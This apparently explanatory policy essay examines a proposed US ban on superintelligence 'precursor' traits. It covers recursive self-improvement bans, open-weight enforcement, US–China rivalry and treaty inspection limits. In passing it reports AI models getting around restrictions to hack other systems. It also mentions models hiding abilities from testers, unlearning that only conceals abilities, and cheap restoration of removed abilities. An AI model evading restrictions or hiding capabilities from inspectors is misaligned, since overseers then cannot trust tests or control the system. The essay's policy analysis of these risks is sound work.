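The bill's ban on "superintelligence precursor" characteristics may matter more than this definition. Del Schlangen's November analysis in Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the introduced text, which defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them, including inside a company. The first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others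 include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

These traits put the real ceiling well below the one in the bill's title. The biologist's thinking aid might be worse than people at most tasks and still be illegal, because the same model could speed up AI research for someone else. The deception trait could cover far weaker systems if a court required only the ability to deceive rather than a tendency to do so, because almost any fluent language model can write a convincing lie. The wording about modification also matters less, because a system can have a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence without being superintelligent.

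### Systems already in use

Schlangen's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw existing AI. When they introduced it, the sponsors said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are traits the bill lists. Schlangen also cited METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic on clearly defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lawyers could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill covers AI that automates research either way. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

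ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, objected to the plan the day it was announced, before the full text was out (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discovery and lower costs for families. He considered these benefits already tangible and many of the worst risks speculative, and argued that safety research should continue alongside development instead of replacing it.

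The sponsors answer that they are not against useful AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. AlphaFold supports this answer, since it is narrow and took far less computation than the pause would cover. The answer is weaker for general models. Anthropic's strongest models, which the bill would probably prohibit, predicted the assembly of a gene-therapy virus better than specialised programs did. The loss to medicine would depend on how much of its progress needs such models, which nobody has measured.

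Some recent events support the sponsors on whether the risks are speculative. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their systems had broken into other companies' systems. It adds that all three had promised to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, but that none took meaningful steps to keep that promise. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused one stage of Astra's training for two weeks. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

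These incidents are good evidence that companies need outside supervision. They don't show that it should take the form of a ban on capabilities, since a government could respond with the monitoring, security rules and testing that ITIF favours. The two sides also argue from different assumptions about existing systems. Schlangen considers it a defect that the bill covers them, but a lawmaker who thinks today's models are already out of control would want it to. The sponsors cannot easily claim that the bill concerns only a future superintelligence.

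The bill would also give the new agency the difficult job of supervising the removal of precursor traits. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, but a charter would not permit a system with a precursor trait. Developers would have to remove the trait first, but experiments on unlearning suggest that attempts to remove an ability often only hide it.

The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the United Kingdom are also considering a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A British ban could apply to the people who build some leading models, because Google DeepMind is based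 in London, but it could not stop the company from moving the work abroad.

### Banning the loop instead of the model

Some lawmakers would start by limiting AI that builds better AI. On 29 September, Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna of California was preparing a broad AI industry bill that included a temporary ban on recursive AI. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes in the new Congress. When an interviewer asked him how it would work, he pointed to the September bill. But as Schlangen noted, that bill's text uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

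A narrower law could prohibit running a cycle in which AI systems choose, carry out and judge research on their successors without people making the important decisions. Unlike a capability ceiling, this law would restrict behaviour, so the biologist could keep a model capable of AI research, provided nobody set it to work in such a cycle. It would be close to Narayanan's recommendation to regulate closed loops instead of computing power.

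Such a law would need to define meaningful human involvement. If AI agents propose 400 experiments a day and one engineer approves them, the engineer has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, which is too little time to understand the plan. A law that required only a human signature would permit this. A better one might require staff to choose the research goals, understand each major change to the training method and be able to stop the work. These requirements would be meant to slow companies down, and companies would object to them for that reason.

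Inspectors would struggle to detect a breach from outside, because the work happens on a company's own computers, and the same chips also serve customers and run ordinary experiments. Inspectors would need the company's records and testimony from its staff. The ban would also not prevent other dangers, since a thief or terrorist can misuse a model that people designed entirely by hand.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

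A law can stop a company from selling a model through its website, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If a government froze the leading American companies at today's level and left open-weight developers alone, users could have equally capable models without any safeguards within about a year, based on the gap O'Brien and colleagues estimated. After that, the open models would move ahead.

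The ceiling therefore has to apply before release, to the few organisations that can afford to train such models. Enforcement after release means pursuing websites that host the files, cloud companies that run them, and finally individuals who have copies. The Sanders and Casar bill would cover those individuals because it prohibits possession. If 100,000 people downloaded a model and the authorities found 99% of the copies, a thousand would remain, and any of them could be copied again.

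Running a large model takes powerful hardware, which gives the authorities some help in enforcing a ceiling. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $39 an hour. Cloud companies could check customers who rent this many, but 13 chips are far too few to trigger a limit designed for data centres.

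Existing law places few duties on people who alter a model. Under European Commission guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on its maker's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. An attacker who restores a missing ability for $100 would use far less than that.

Despite these difficulties, a ceiling on leading developers could slow open-weight developers, who learn from the leaders' published methods and sometimes from their models' answers. It would not stop them, and the best open-weight models now come from China.

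### Rival states

The table for Alder and Birch also describes two countries, but no government above them can impose a charge. ITIF argues that China would continue if the United States stopped, so a ban would give China the lead and leave the risk in place. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the United States to seek such an agreement and to use export controls, and Casar compared this with Cold War agreements.

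ITIF is right that an American ban would not bind China. But whether a lead over China is worth having depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence, and Aguirre argues against racing because he doubts that anyone could. A country could also adopt a ceiling that takes effect only when a rival adopts an equivalent one and lapses if the rival cheats.

Campaigners have drafted agreements along these lines. Miotti, then at Conjecture, published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in November 2023. It proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The parties would also negotiate an agency to enforce the treaty, test emergency plans and protect whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example agreement, which countries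 would put into effect in stages, and considers halting progress for decades if necessary. Much of the agreement concerns finding existing AI chips and monitoring them.

Neither the United States nor China has adopted a capability ceiling. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

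China's economic planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This is a notable change of tone, but a country can set standards and issue warnings while still taking part in an AI race. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, has asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which would be more modest than a ban.

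### What an inspector can check

If the two governments agreed on a ceiling and let inspectors into each other's data centres, the inspectors could answer some questions much better than others.

| Question | Method | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model above the ceiling? | Test it with strong elicitation | Strong if it completes the forbidden tasks |
| Is this model below the ceiling? | Run the same tests | Weak, because the testers may have missed an ability or the model may have hidden it |
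| Is the model in use the one they tested? | Compare digital fingerprints of the weights | Strong for machines they can reach |
| Is there a stronger model elsewhere? | Search for other sites and interview staff | Weak |
| How many AI chips does this site have? | Count them and measure the electricity | Strong |
| What did the chips compute? | Read the logs and repeat parts of the work | Moderate, if they can see the code and data |

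A digital fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the number. If the model running today has the same fingerprint as the one that passed last month, the inspector knows they are the same model. A match doesn't show whether a second model is running in another building.

Capability tests also require trust that rivals may not have. To run them properly, inspectors need access to the model with its safeguards off for long enough to try several scaffolds and some fine-tuning. The host country would fear that the inspectors would steal the weights or learn what its systems could do. The inspectors' country would fear that the tests, some of them about weapons, would teach the host what to build or how to train a model to fail them.

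Limits on chips are easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips without seeing the model. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from satellites or grid operators. But the 13 chips that could run a large stolen or downloaded model draw about nine kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on very large training runs long before they could enforce one on what a finished model does. For small sites and secret research, they would depend largely on whistleblowers, which is why Miotti's treaty protects them.
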